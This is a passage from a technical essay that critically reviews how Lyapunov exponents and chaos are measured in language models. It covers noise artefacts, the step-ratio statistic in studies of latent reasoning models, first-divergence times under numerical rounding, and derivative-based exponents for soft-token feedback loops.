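After step 1, the logarithm of the distance stays level. A line fitted to steps 0 to 5 has a slope of about 0.01 per step, while a line fitted from step 1 onward has a slope of zero. In fewer dimensions the jump is much larger. With 1,000 Gaussian vectors in three dimensions, the typical nearest distance is about 0.2 and the typical distance between two vectors is about 2. The logarithm therefore jumps by about 2.3, and the slope over steps 0 to 5 is about 0.3. That slope would look like strong chaos to anyone who saw only the number, but a plot would show a jump followed by a flat line.

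Wolf's method hides the jump because it repeatedly replaces the neighbour. If it did so at every step without checking the direction, the 768-dimensional noise would give 0.07 per step for the whole recording. Replacing the neighbour every ten steps would give 0.007. A real exponent should not depend on the replacement interval in this way, so varying the interval is a useful test. The direction check also fails in this noise. Wolf and colleagues usually accept a turn of at most 0.2 or 0.3 radians (11 to 17 degrees), but the directions from one vector to any two others are about 60 degrees apart. No suitable replacement exists, so the program has to relax its limit or keep the old pair.

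The calculation also shows that a genuine exponent would be hard to detect in such data. If neighbours start at 93 percent of the typical distance, the gap between them can grow by only 8 percent before it reaches that distance, and a system that doubled its gaps every step would get there in a fraction of a step. Real hidden states don't spread equally in all directions, so their nearest neighbours may be much closer relative to the typical distance. Comparing the two distances before fitting would show how much the gaps can grow.

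Noise that varies slowly is harder to recognize, because the distance between neighbours doesn't jump all at once. In a random walk, where each state is the previous one plus a random step, the distance between two initially close stretches grows roughly with the square root of time. The logarithm of that distance rises by 1.15 between steps 1 and 10, an average of 0.13 per step, and by another 1.15 between steps 10 and 100, an average of 0.013 per step. In a short recording, the early part of this curve can look straight. Hegger and colleagues suggest plotting both time and distance on logarithmic scales, where square-root growth becomes a line with slope one half.

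Dämmig and Mitschke analysed positive exponents from random series in 1993, and Tanaka, Aihara and Taki took up the problem later in the decade. Noise can also mislead when it is added to an orderly signal. Luo, Nakamura and Small point out in *Surrogate data method applied to nonlinear time series* that a periodic orbit, whose exponent should be zero, can get a slightly positive one when noise disturbs it. Two passes through the same point of the cycle differ only by noise. The search picks two passes whose noise happens to be similar at that point, but the noise is no longer similar at the next point, so the passes seem to diverge.

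Noise can lower the estimate for a chaotic system. When Wolf and colleagues added enough noise to the Hénon map, their estimate of the exponent was too low. The noise had moved the neighbours further apart at the start, while the size of the attractor still limited how far apart they could get. Noise can also raise the estimate for a periodic system, which makes the two kinds of system harder to tell apart.

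Some methods estimate all the Lyapunov exponents at once by fitting local linear rules around each state. Hegger and colleagues note that such an algorithm can't check whether the data follow any rule, so it computes a complete set of meaningless exponents from random data without warning.

### Newer estimators for short series

Recent methods need little data when the system is simple. Velichko, Belyaev and Boriskov (2025), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Largest Lyapunov Exponents*, replace the search for diverging pairs with forecasts. They train a predictor on part of a series, forecast the rest one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, and plot the average logarithm of the forecast error. A small forecast error acts like a small initial gap, so in a chaotic system it should grow at the rate given by the exponent.

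They tested the method on the logistic map and three other one-variable maps, at 500 parameter settings each. With series of only 450 points, the estimates accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in the true positive exponents. Accuracy collapsed when the signal-to-noise ratio was below about 27 decibels, the level at which the noise amplitude is roughly 4.5 percent of the signal's.

Forecasting avoids the jump that independent noise produces, because the error is already at full size one step ahead and doesn't grow. Slowly varying noise can still make the error grow. If each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a random amount, even an ideal predictor's typical error rises from 44 percent of the series' standard deviation at one step ahead to 81 percent at five steps. The natural logarithm of the error rises by an average of 0.15 per step, although the system isn't chaotic.

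Negative exponents are harder to measure, because neighbouring trajectories soon become indistinguishable. Once a system has settled on a stable cycle, its recording doesn't show how fast it would return after a disturbance. *Equation-Free Period-Aware Forecast-Error Contraction for Estimating Negative Largest Lyapunov Exponents* (Velichko, N'Gbo and Pham, 2026) therefore uses many short runs from different starts. It measures how fast forecast errors shrink, comparing states at the same point of the cycle, and accepts a rate only if it agrees across at least two different waiting times before the measurement starts. This agreement matters because an early stretch can fit a straight line almost perfectly and still have the wrong slope.

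With 5,000 runs at each setting of the logistic map, the method returned an exponent for 92 of 112 stable settings, with an average error of 0.025. On a two-variable map, it returned exponents for 83 to 90 percent of 948 stable settings, depending on which quantity the researchers recorded, with average errors of about 0.01.

A language model that works through thousands of problems in a few latent steps each also produces many short runs. But in these tests, every run at a given setting followed the same rule, and the state had one or two coordinates. A latent reasoning model's state has hundreds of coordinates, and its rule differs for every problem because each latent step also depends on the problem text.

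### The step-ratio statistic in CODI and COCONUT

The Lyapunov sensitivity that Duraipandian and colleagues computed for the CODI and COCONUT versions of GPT-2 small is much simpler and uses no neighbours. COCONUT's training starts with written reasoning and gradually replaces the steps with hidden vectors. CODI trains a teacher that reasons in words alongside a student that reasons in hidden vectors, and the student learns to match the teacher's hidden state just before the answer. The study also included versions whose training added SIM-CoT, which ties each hidden vector to one written step of the solution.

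From the six hidden vectors for each problem, z₁ to z₆, the researchers computed

$$\lambda(t)=\ln\frac{\lVert z_{t+1}-z_t\rVert}{\lVert z_t-z_{t-1}\rVert}$$

The estimated divergence rate is the logarithm of the ratio of one step's length to the previous step's length. It is described as a stand-in that avoids running the model again. Positive values are interpreted as local divergence and negative values as convergence.

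The average of this statistic depends on only two of the steps. If sₜ is the length of the step from zₜ to zₜ₊₁, then λ(t) = ln sₜ − ln sₜ₋₁. Over T states, adding up the values cancels every term except the first and last:

$$\frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=2}^{T-1}\lambda(t)=\frac{1}{T-2}\,\ln\frac{s_{T-1}}{s_1}$$

With six states, the average is a quarter of ln(s₅/s₁), so the three steps in between have no effect on it. Averaging over thousands of problems makes this number more precise, but it still depends only on the first and last steps.

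The logistic map shows how far the statistic can be from an exponent. From 0.2, the first six states are 0.2, 0.64, 0.9216, 0.2890, 0.8219 and 0.5854:

| t | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ(t) | −0.45 | 0.81 | −0.17 | −0.81 | −0.16 |

The average is negative, although the true exponent is ln 2, or about +0.69. A longer recording doesn't help. The average could stay away from zero only if the last step grew or shrank exponentially with the length of the recording. No step on this map can be longer than 1, which rules out growth, and for almost every starting point the steps don't shrink exponentially either. The average therefore tends to zero as the recording gets longer. With 1,000 values, for example, it lies between −0.006 and 0.001 if the last step is longer than 0.001.

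For a system with a fixed rule F, zₜ₊₁ − zₜ equals F(zₜ) − F(zₜ₋₁), so the statistic measures how the gap between successive states of the same trajectory changes. A Theiler window excludes such pairs. The statistic does give the right answer when a trajectory is converging to an attracting fixed point. For example, in the logistic map with 2.5 in place of 4, λ(t) approaches the true exponent of −0.69 as the trajectory converges to the fixed point at 0.6.

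However, shrinking steps don't prove that a system is stable. Under a rule that halves x and doubles y, a trajectory that starts with y at exactly zero moves toward the origin in ever shorter steps, and λ(t) is −0.69 throughout. But any neighbour with a slightly different y moves away from it, and the largest exponent is +0.69.

The study's measure of direction has a baseline problem. Direction consistency is the cosine of the angle between successive steps: +1 means that the trajectory continues straight ahead, 0 that it turns at a right angle, and −1 that it reverses. The researchers describe the steps of the original CODI as consistently opposing. But random points also give negative values. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are independent draws from one distribution with total variance V, the two steps share the point z₂, which enters the first with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign. Hence

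$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z_3-z_2)\cdot(z_2-z_1)\big]=-V,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_2-z_1\rVert^2=2V$$

and in a space with many independent directions, the cosine is close to −V/2V, or −1/2. Geometrically, three random points in such a space are almost equally far apart and form a nearly equilateral triangle, so going from one to the next and on to the third means turning through 120 degrees. A value of −0.5 is therefore no evidence of reversal. If the states are correlated noise, each keeping a fraction a of the previous one, the cosine is about −(1−a)/2, which covers everything from −1/2 to 0.

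These baselines assume that all six vectors come from the same distribution, but the study's plots suggest they don't. In both models, the directions with the most variance mainly separate vectors by latent step. For COCONUT, the average paths for correct and incorrect answers are almost identical zigzags. Much of the step-length and direction profile may therefore come from six typical positions that the model visits regardless of the problem. A surrogate test that swaps vectors between problems at the same latent step would show how much.

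The main evidence for instability is COCONUT's positive spike at t = 3, which Duraipandian and colleagues interpret as the model branching into several lines of reasoning. They also report that COCONUT's step from the second to the third vector is unusually short. The formula gives a positive value whenever a normal step follows a short one, so the spike may just reflect that short step. For the original CODI, they describe step lengths as roughly uniform and the sensitivity as negative but near neutral, and they conclude from this that its states converge as time goes to infinity.

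Other results in the paper are inconsistent. SIM-CoT makes CODI's sensitivity more negative, which the researchers interpret as stronger convergence, but in a three-dimensional plot its states spread outward from the centre, which they interpret as divergence. Another plot shows the last states of COCONUT, the supposedly expanding model, gathering in what they call a localized attractor region. They also conclude that shorter paths lead to correct answers in CODI, but they measured slightly longer paths for correct answers in both models.

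Several of these plots use dynamic mode decomposition, which fits a linear rule to a sequence of states and classifies the rule's components as stable or unstable. Six states give only five transitions to fit. In 768 dimensions, a linear rule can fit any five transitions exactly if the first five states are linearly independent, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the model follows a linear rule.

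Elsewhere, the paper more cautiously calls the positive and negative values "potential signatures" of exploration and stabilization, and says that linking them to reasoning would need further causal tests. It notes that shrinking steps need not lead to a correct solution, and that direction consistency describes geometry, not the quality of reasoning. It leaves longer chains of latent steps, larger models and other datasets to future work.

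Duraipandian and colleagues ran one test closer to the definition of an exponent. They added random noise to the model's input vectors, reran each problem three times, and measured how far each latent vector moved as a share of its length. They report results for the SIM-CoT versions at three noise levels. At the two lower levels, the vectors moved more on problems that the model got wrong. COCONUT's vectors moved more than CODI's at every level, which the researchers attribute to COCONUT's vectors being shorter, so that the same displacement is a larger share of their length. This comparison measures the size of the displacement, but stability depends on how the displacement changes from step to step. An average growth rate could be calculated by dividing the sixth vector's displacement by the first's, taking the logarithm, and dividing the result by five. The original versions of both models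 would need the same test, because the contrast between a stable CODI and an unstable COCONUT is sharpest in those versions.

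## Perturbing the input and comparing two runs of a text generator

A researcher with access to the model can run it twice from slightly different inputs and measure the distance between the hidden states after each token. The researcher then doesn't have to search a short recording for nearby states. But the results are hard to interpret because the generated tokens can't change by small amounts.

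### Runs that agree and then jump apart

Jaca and colleagues used this method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with prompts such as a request for a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so sampling added no randomness. They left the prompt's words unchanged and added a small random perturbation to its embedding vectors, with a total length r between 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴. They then compared the two runs by cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) in a sliding window of 16 tokens. Windows of 8 and 32 tokens gave similar results.

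About 90 percent of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first both runs produce identical text, and the perturbation shows up only in the hidden states, where the distance between the runs may even shrink, giving a negative finite-time exponent. Once the tokens differ, the distance jumps and soon saturates. Jaca and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the distance before saturation, but the fits generally had a low coefficient of determination (R²), the share of the variation that a curve accounts for. They therefore also measured the first-divergence time, the number of tokens until the two texts first differ, and they interpret shorter times as stronger chaos.

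They also found that a perturbation of one token grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle, its size was proportional to r to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. This power relates the size of the effect to the size of the cause and doesn't involve time, so it is not a Lyapunov exponent. A power of 1 means that halving the change at the input halves the change in the hidden state, which is how any smooth function responds to a small enough change.

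For very small r, this proportionality broke down because of rounding. The model ran in FP16, a 16-bit number format that stores values between 0.5 and 1 in steps of about 0.0005, and the disturbance in the hidden states never fell below roughly that size. Jaca and colleagues report that the response was still proportional to r at the values used in the main experiments, 0.00035 and 0.0004. These values are slightly below the minimum disturbance, but r measures the change at the input, while the minimum applies to hidden states, after the early layers have enlarged the change. Rounding is more of a concern in a later test with different attention windows, which used r = 0.0001. Repeating that test in 32-bit arithmetic would show whether rounding affected the results.

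### How a threshold produces the same pattern

To choose a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and greedy decoding takes the highest. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, prove that if a disturbance changes each logit by at most ε, the choice stays the same whenever the top two logits are more than 2ε apart. Two runs can therefore first choose different tokens only where the top two logits are within 2ε of each other. After that, the runs have different input texts, and Kasa and colleagues point out that any further divergence may be an ordinary response to that difference.

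A toy generator can produce the same pattern without any growth. Suppose it has two tokens, A and B, and at each step computes a margin, the score of A minus the score of B. It writes A if the margin is positive and B otherwise. The margin is a fixed but complicated function of the text so far, with values spread evenly between −1 and 1, plus a small constant set by the prompt. In a second run, we raise that constant by 0.01.

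As long as the texts agree, the two margins differ by exactly 0.01. The runs choose differently only if the first margin is between -0.01 and 0. This has a probability of 0.005 per token, so the first different choice takes 200 tokens on average. After that, the margins are unrelated and differ by about 0.67 on average. A plot of the distance would show a flat stretch, a jump and then saturation, much like the plots from the real model.

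Small differences can grow more in a real transformer than in the toy, because the model processes later tokens using stored attention data from earlier ones, and this data carries the differences forward. But each such transfer also moves up a layer. In this 28-layer model, a disturbance in the prompt therefore passes through at most 28 layers before reaching any later hidden state, whether the text is 50 tokens long or 3,000. The only path from the top layer back to the bottom is through the written token, which blocks small differences completely. So while the texts agree, growth can't compound with every token as it does with every step of the logistic map. Jones's feedback loops reopen this path by returning an average of token vectors. In these loops, rounding differences grow in chaotic regimes and usually shrink near periodic orbits.

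Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, provide evidence that near ties between the top two logits determine when two runs of a real model diverge. They ran the same models on the same prompts in FP16 and BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits, and 49 to 100 percent of the outputs differed, depending on the model and benchmark. For TinyLlama-1.1B, 59 of 100 pairs of answers to math problems diverged. The median gap between the top two logits at the point of divergence was about 0.00001, and 30 of the 59 were exact ties in BF16. In matched pairs that agreed, the median gap was about 5.9.

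The rounding error accumulated over TinyLlama's 22 layers did not distinguish steps where the token changed from steps where it didn't. Du and colleagues also recomputed the final logits in 32-bit arithmetic, but only at near ties, which were about 1 percent of steps. This raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU, but the benefit disappeared when the model processed eight or more prompts at once. Unlike a single perturbation of the prompt, rounding adds new errors at every layer, but the token is chosen the same way in both cases.

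An experiment could distinguish growth from thresholds by measuring how the waiting time changes with the size of the perturbation. In the toy example, dividing the perturbation by ten makes the average wait ten times as long, 2,000 tokens instead of 200. If perturbations grew exponentially at a rate of 0.1 per token, the same reduction would add only about 23 tokens, the time they need to grow tenfold. The main experiments in *Chaos in reason* varied r by only a factor of two. The test needs perturbations that span several powers of ten, and it needs higher precision than FP16, because FP16 rounding leaves little room for smaller perturbations and much larger ones change the first token.

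### The fit window sets the exponent

Suppose the distance between two runs stays at 10⁻⁴, jumps to 1 in a single step and stays there. Its natural logarithm rises by 9.21. If we divide this by the length of the window, the "exponent" is 0.46 per token over 20 tokens and 0.23 over 40, although the jump is the same. With a fitted line, the result also depends on where in the window the jump falls:

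| Window | Tokens after the jump | End-to-end rate | Slope of fitted line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 10 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 20 tokens | 2 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 40 tokens | 20 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 40 tokens | 4 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

A fit to a single jump never has an R² much above 0.75, and the R² is much lower if the jump comes near the end of the window. If the window runs from the first token to just before saturation, the jump falls near the end, which may explain the poor fits that Jaca and colleagues obtained. Ending the window before the jump doesn't give a positive exponent, because the distance is flat or shrinking up to that point.

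Averaging over many pairs can hide the jumps. If each pair jumps once, at a random time, the average logarithm of the distance rises gradually even though no single pair's does. If the distance jumps from 10⁻⁴ to 1 after an average wait of 200 tokens, this average initially rises by 0.046 per token, and its early part looks like a straight line. Smoothing over tokens has a similar effect. When Jaca and colleagues used a separate model to turn each sentence into one vector, the runs separated more gradually, which they attributed to pooling many tokens.

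Jumps also distort growth rates within a single pass through a network. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, changed the input of Llama 3.1 8B in extremely small steps and divided each change in the final hidden vector by the size of the step. The median ratio was zero because rounding removed most of the changes. The mean was 3.8 million on one set of prompts and 8.8 million on another, because a few steps caused small jumps, and dividing those jumps by the tiny step size gave very large ratios.

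Islam and colleagues describe this as chaos, but one of their experiments suggests that rounding inflates their measurements. For one prompt and direction, a single measurement gave a sensitivity above 900, although the largest possible value for the exact function was 615. When they averaged 100 slightly shifted runs, the estimate fell to about 600. They report that rounding removes the smallest perturbations, rounding errors dominate the response to somewhat larger ones, and the model's own sensitivity determines the response to the largest.

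### Growth rates for gaps of a given size

Physicists who study turbulence have a related problem, because tiny errors and large errors grow at different rates. Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues, in *Predictability in the large*, introduced the finite-size Lyapunov exponent to measure growth at a stated error size. Cencini and Torcini, in *Linear and nonlinear information flow in spatially extended systems*, give a version for systems that move in steps:

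$$\lambda(\delta)=\frac{\big\langle \ln\big(\delta(\tau)/\delta\big)\big\rangle}{\langle\tau\rangle}$$

Here τ is the number of steps a gap of size δ takes to grow by a chosen factor, usually no more than two. The size of the gap at that moment is δ(τ), and the angle brackets denote averages over many trials. As δ approaches zero, λ(δ) approaches the ordinary largest exponent, so in a chaotic system λ(δ) levels off at a positive value for small gaps.

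Cencini and Torcini derived formulas for two simple maps. The tent map doubles numbers up to 0.5 and folds the rest back, and its exponent is ln 2. The circle map adds a constant and drops the whole-number part, and its exponent is zero. Their formulas give these values:

| Gap δ | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent map | 0.693 | 0.692 | 0.683 | 0.59 |
| Circle map | 0.0009 | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.24 |

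At a gap of 0.1, both maps have a clearly positive growth rate. Only smaller gaps distinguish the chaotic map from the non-chaotic one. The toy generator resembles the circle map: its rate falls from about 0.02 to about 0.0004 when the perturbation shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001.

The circle map's positive values also depend on how we measure distance. They arise when one orbit has passed 1 and restarted near 0 while the other is still just below 1. If we measure the gap around the circle instead of along the line, it never changes, and the finite-size exponent is zero for every δ. Valadão and colleagues warn about this dependence, which the ordinary exponent doesn't have. For the same pair of runs in *Chaos in reason*, some distance measures jumped at the first differing token and others rose gradually, so their finite-size exponents would probably differ.

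For a language model, a finite-size exponent would give the average rate at which gaps of size δ grow, for a given set of prompts and a given choice of distance. This rate is useful for predicting how long two runs will stay close. It would be evidence of chaos only if it stayed positive and roughly constant over a wide range of small gaps, all above the rounding floor.

### Irregular motion with negative exponents

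Some systems move irregularly for a very long time even though small gaps between their states shrink. *Stable chaos* (Politi and Torcini, 2009) reviews this behaviour, which physicists found in chains of simple maps that influence their neighbours. Each map has a discontinuity, a point where its output changes abruptly. Two nearby states usually move closer together, but if they land on opposite sides of the discontinuity, the gap between them immediately becomes large. In *Dynamical formation of stable irregular transients in discontinuous map systems*, Zou, Guan and Lai (2009) found that such a system repeatedly approaches a boundary between regions that lead to different final orbits, then jumps to a remote part of its state space.

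In *Emergence of chaotic behaviour in linearly stable systems*, Ginelli, Livi and Politi reduce the mechanism to a simple random model. At each step, a gap either jumps to a large value, with probability proportional to its size, or shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose that factor is one half and the chance of jumping equals the gap's current size. A gap of 10⁻⁴ then has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of ever jumping. In a single unit, every disturbance eventually dies out, but in a long chain, a disturbance can survive by spreading to neighbouring units first.

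A finite chain eventually settles into a periodic orbit, but the average time to reach it can grow exponentially with the chain's length. Politi and Torcini consider the periodic state practically unreachable even in a chain of only 100 maps. They also replaced the discontinuity with a steep but continuous slope. The largest exponent stayed negative for slopes up to about 0.0003 of the map's range in width and became positive for wider ones.

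A greedy text generator has some of the same features. Token choice is discontinuous, and Jaca and colleagues saw distances shrink before the texts separated. If each token depends only on a fixed number of earlier tokens, the generator must also repeat itself eventually, because the number of possible contexts is finite. With this model's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a window of 3,096, there are more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts, so repetition could in principle take too long to observe.

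To show stable chaos, a researcher would have to let the model write far beyond the end of an ordinary answer and measure how long the text stays irregular before it repeats. That time should grow exponentially with the size of the context window, and small disturbances should shrink on average between token changes. The runs in *Chaos in reason* stop when the answer is finished, so they can't show stable chaos. Even if longer runs did, the result would be evidence against a positive Lyapunov exponent, because the exponents in stable chaos are negative.

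### The argument for chaos in *Chaos in reason*

Jaca and colleagues recognize that the token choice acts as a threshold and prevents a robust estimate of the largest exponent. They still consider the jumps consistent with chaos in discrete systems, where nearby trajectories stay close through weakly expanding regions and separate quickly when they meet a strongly expanding direction. They also point out that the hidden states remain bounded, and that different distance measures and sentence vectors all show the runs separating. They cite the paper's recurrence and dimension results as further support.

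The agreement between measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because once two texts differ, almost any reasonable comparison of their hidden states or sentences will show a difference. The agreement rules out an artefact of one distance measure, but it doesn't show whether growth or a near tie caused the texts to differ.

They also computed Jacobians for the parts of each layer. Attention and the feed-forward networks can stretch a disturbance in at least one direction, and normalization, which rescales the vectors, counteracts this. They compared this combination to the stretching and folding that produce chaos in simple systems. But stretching in a single step doesn't imply lasting growth, as in the earlier example of the matrix A. When they tested whole layers, they found growth only near the start of the network and shrinkage near the end.

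The attention-window experiment tests their proposed mechanism more directly. They let each token attend only to the most recent w tokens and measured how long the two runs wrote the same text:

- With w = 1, no token could read any other, and the runs never separated.
- With very small windows, they separated almost at once.
- With intermediate windows, they stayed together for as long as the experiment ran.
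- With large windows, which kept the perturbed prompt in view, they separated again after a delay.

Jaca and colleagues conclude that attention carries the chaotic growth of the perturbation. The experiment supports part of this conclusion, that attention carries the perturbation, but this would be true of any transformer because attention is the only component that moves information between token positions.

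With an intermediate window of w tokens, each layer can carry the prompt's influence forward by at most w − 1 tokens, so in a 28-layer model it is gone after at most 28(w − 1) tokens, or 420 for a window of 16. If the two texts still agree at that point, the runs are identical from then on. In a chaotic map, the difference between two orbits grows without further reference to the starting point, whereas here it disappears unless the model can keep reading the perturbed prompt. With a large window, the perturbation therefore acts more like a small permanent change to the generator's settings than like a different starting position.

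Jaca and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusions than in their abstract, where they report "hallmark signatures of chaos". They conclude that there is evidence for the "possibility" of chaos, and recommend using exponents and dimensions as comparative tools rather than precise values. They also note that they studied trajectories in only one model. First-divergence times can reasonably be used for comparisons too, as long as the prompts, number format and perturbation size are the same in each case.

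### Sensitivity and reproducibility

The experiment does establish that a perturbation of less than a thousandth, far smaller than any change to the prompt's wording, is often enough to change the text this model generates in a greedy run. The text can first differ long after the perturbation, at a point that varies widely between runs.

Ordinary computing produces perturbations of this kind, because the result of adding many rounded numbers depends on the order, and different hardware adds in different orders. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested a larger model from the same family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with greedy decoding in 12 configurations that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The model's text differed between configurations for more than 90 percent of the problems in a mathematics benchmark when it ran in BF16, and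 for 2.2 percent when it ran in 32-bit arithmetic.

These differences can affect the answers. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 configurations in BF16 and didn't vary at all in 32-bit arithmetic. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens often have almost equal probabilities in reasoning models. These models write long answers, so near ties can occur at many points. They recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who reports a single greedy run. Their own system stores the weights in 16 bits to save memory and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. Fewer than 3.4 percent of its outputs diverged.

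## Exponents computed from the derivatives of models that feed back on themselves

The best evidence about Lyapunov exponents in language models comes from models that feed vectors back into themselves without choosing a token. In an ordinary text generator, choosing a token keeps small differences from being fed back. With a fixed prompt, a model that feeds back vectors can apply the same rule at every step. Anyone with the weights can compute the derivatives of that rule, without searching a recording for nearby states or waiting for two texts to differ.

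### The Benettin method

Benettin, Galgani, Giorgilli and Strelcyn published the standard method in 1980. It follows a set of infinitely small displacements along one trajectory:

1. Run the system and discard the first stretch, so that the trajectory has time to reach its long-term behaviour.
2. Choose k directions at right angles to each other, each of length 1, and make them the columns of a matrix Q₀.
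3. Multiply Q₀ by the Jacobian at the current state, which turns and stretches each direction as the next step of the system would.
4. Use a QR decomposition to split the result into a matrix Q₁, whose columns are again at right angles and of length 1, and a triangular matrix R₁, whose diagonal entries are the stretch factors.
5. Repeat with Q₁ at the next state, and so on for N steps, then average the logarithms of the stretch factors.

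$$J_nQ_{n-1}=Q_nR_n,\qquad \lambda_i\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\,(R_n)_{ii}$$

The first direction turns toward the fastest growth, so its average growth rate gives the largest exponent. The QR step removes the part of the second direction that points along the first, so the second direction's average gives the second-largest exponent, and so on. Without this step, all the directions would soon point the same way and give the same exponent.

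The first few steps can distort the estimated exponent. For example, the matrix A from an earlier section stretches some displacements fivefold before they shrink. Starting from the direction (0, 1), the first four stretch factors are 5.02, 1.00, 0.75 and 0.67, and later ones keep falling toward 0.5. The average logarithm over the first 100 steps is −0.62. If we discard the first ten steps and average over the next 100, we get −0.67, which is closer to the true exponent of −0.69.

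A derivative describes neighbours that are infinitely close, so the gap between them never saturates. Computing exponents from derivatives also works in high-dimensional spaces, where a recording may contain no close neighbours.

A cheaper version replaces the Jacobian with a twin, a second trajectory that starts very close to the first. After every step, the program moves the twin back to its original distance ε. Jones, who used this version for most measurements, describes how rounding can distort it. If rounding adds noise of relative size σ to both trajectories, the program measures approximately

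$$\max\left\{\lambda,\ \ln\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

Suppose the true exponent is −0.5 and the rounding noise is 10⁻⁷. A twin at distance 10⁻⁶ gives the right answer, but a twin at 10⁻⁸ gives +2.65. Jones found false positive exponents of this kind in early runs of 70-billion-parameter models, where one normalization step used single precision. Changing ε exposes the error, because the true exponent doesn't depend on ε.

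It is sensible to test any such program on a system whose exponent is known, such as the Lorenz system. Schötz and Boers (2025), in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, give its largest exponent as about 0.906 per unit of time, so errors grow by a factor of e (about 2.72) every 1.1 units, a period called the Lyapunov time. Their forecasts allow an independent check of this value. The rounding error in 64-bit arithmetic is about 2⁻⁵², and at this rate it should reach half the system's standard deviation after about 35 Lyapunov times. Their forecasts from 64-bit data stayed within that limit for 36 Lyapunov times, and those of a standard equation solver did so for 32.

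### What the method leaves uncertain

The result is still a finite-time exponent. According to *A New Route to Chaos through the Geometric Composition of Non-Normal Amplification* (2026), growth rates over L steps approach the largest exponent λ₁ on a scale set by e^(−L(λ₁−λ₂)), where λ₂ is the second-largest. If the two differ by 0.1 per step, this quantity falls by a factor of e every ten steps. For the matrix A, both exponents are −0.69, so its average converges slowly. Growth also varies along a chaotic trajectory. In two sets of Jones's loops, the median difference between the exponent over 300 steps and the exponent over 2,000 steps was 0.02 in one set and 0.03 in the other, but the largest difference was 0.30.

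A system can also look chaotic for a long time and then settle. Jones ran 384 apparently chaotic loops for 100,000 steps, and 65 of them settled into a periodic orbit after 600 to 97,500 steps.

The starting point can matter even more. *Lyapunov Analysis of Chimera States in Globally Coupled Stuart-Landau oscillators* (2019) notes that exponents don't depend on the chosen trajectory if the dynamics are ergodic, meaning typical long trajectories visit the same states in the same proportions. Language-model loops aren't necessarily ergodic. In one of Jones's models, one starting point led to chaos with an exponent of +0.095, while another at the same setting led to repeating text with an exponent of −1.29. Changing the prompt changes the map itself, so an exponent for one prompt doesn't describe the model in general.

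### Feeding an average token back into a language model

Jones gave a model a fixed prompt followed by one extra input vector, x. The softmax function turns the model's token scores into probabilities. Instead of choosing a token, Jones's program averages all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds this "soft token" back in place of x:

$$F(x)=\sum_t p_t(x)\,e_t,\qquad p(x)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z(x)}{T}\right)$$

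Here eₜ is the vector for token t, z(x) is the list of scores, and T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. In most experiments, Jones also steered the model by adding a fixed vector, scaled by a strength α, to the residual stream at a middle layer.

This loop is an autonomous map because the prompt and the steering never change and each soft token replaces the previous one, so x is the complete state. Each soft token is a weighted average of token vectors, so it stays inside a closed, bounded region. The map is also smooth, except in mixture-of-experts models, which send different inputs through different parts of the network. The loop therefore meets the conditions of Oseledets' theorem, and its exponents exist for almost every state with respect to any invariant measure.

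The derivative of one step has a simple form:

$$DF(x)=\frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\,J(x)$$

J(x) measures how much the transformer's final hidden state moves when x moves. Σₚ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors under the current probabilities, and it is large when several tokens with different vectors are likely. This form of the formula applies to models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B that use the same vectors to read tokens and to score them. At a test state, the formula matched automatic differentiation to about one part in 10¹³.

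The formula helps explain where chaos occurs. At very high temperatures, dividing by T makes every step shrink the gaps between trajectories, so all starting points converge to one fixed point. At very low temperatures, one token usually has almost all the probability, so Σₚ nearly vanishes. In four long sweeps without steering, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, interspersed with periodic behaviour. Convergence is mathematically guaranteed only above a temperature of at least 2,700, far above this range.

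Jones called a loop chaotic if its largest exponent exceeded 0.001 and it had no period of up to 32 steps. He discarded the first 300 steps of each run and measured the next 300. On a 512 × 512 grid of temperature and steering strength, 30.1 percent of the loops were chaotic, and raising the threshold to 0.005 lowered the share only to 29.8 percent. In a random sample of these chaotic loops, 74 percent stayed chaotic for 100,000 steps. At 448 settings sampled from two grids, exponents from exact derivatives agreed with those from twins to within 0.0041.

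These results cover each part of the definition of chaos. The motion is deterministic and bounded, the exponent is positive, and no period appears in a very long run. The results don't prove that the motion stays chaotic forever, and Jones doesn't claim they do.

Chaos is common in these loops. Eleven of fourteen models without mixture-of-experts routing became chaotic through temperature alone, and steering produced chaos in Llama-3.3-70B. The main steering vector came from the difference between philosophical and everyday sentences. It made 6.8 percent of the settings on one grid chaotic, while three random vectors of the same length gave 7.6, 8.3 and 12.5 percent, so the vector's meaning isn't what causes the chaos. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, steering adds growth mainly by making several tokens compete. The readout (the step from the final hidden state to the soft token) contributed 2.58 more to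 the logarithmic growth per step in chaotic loops than in nearly unsteered loops at the same temperature, while the rest of the network contributed about the same in both.

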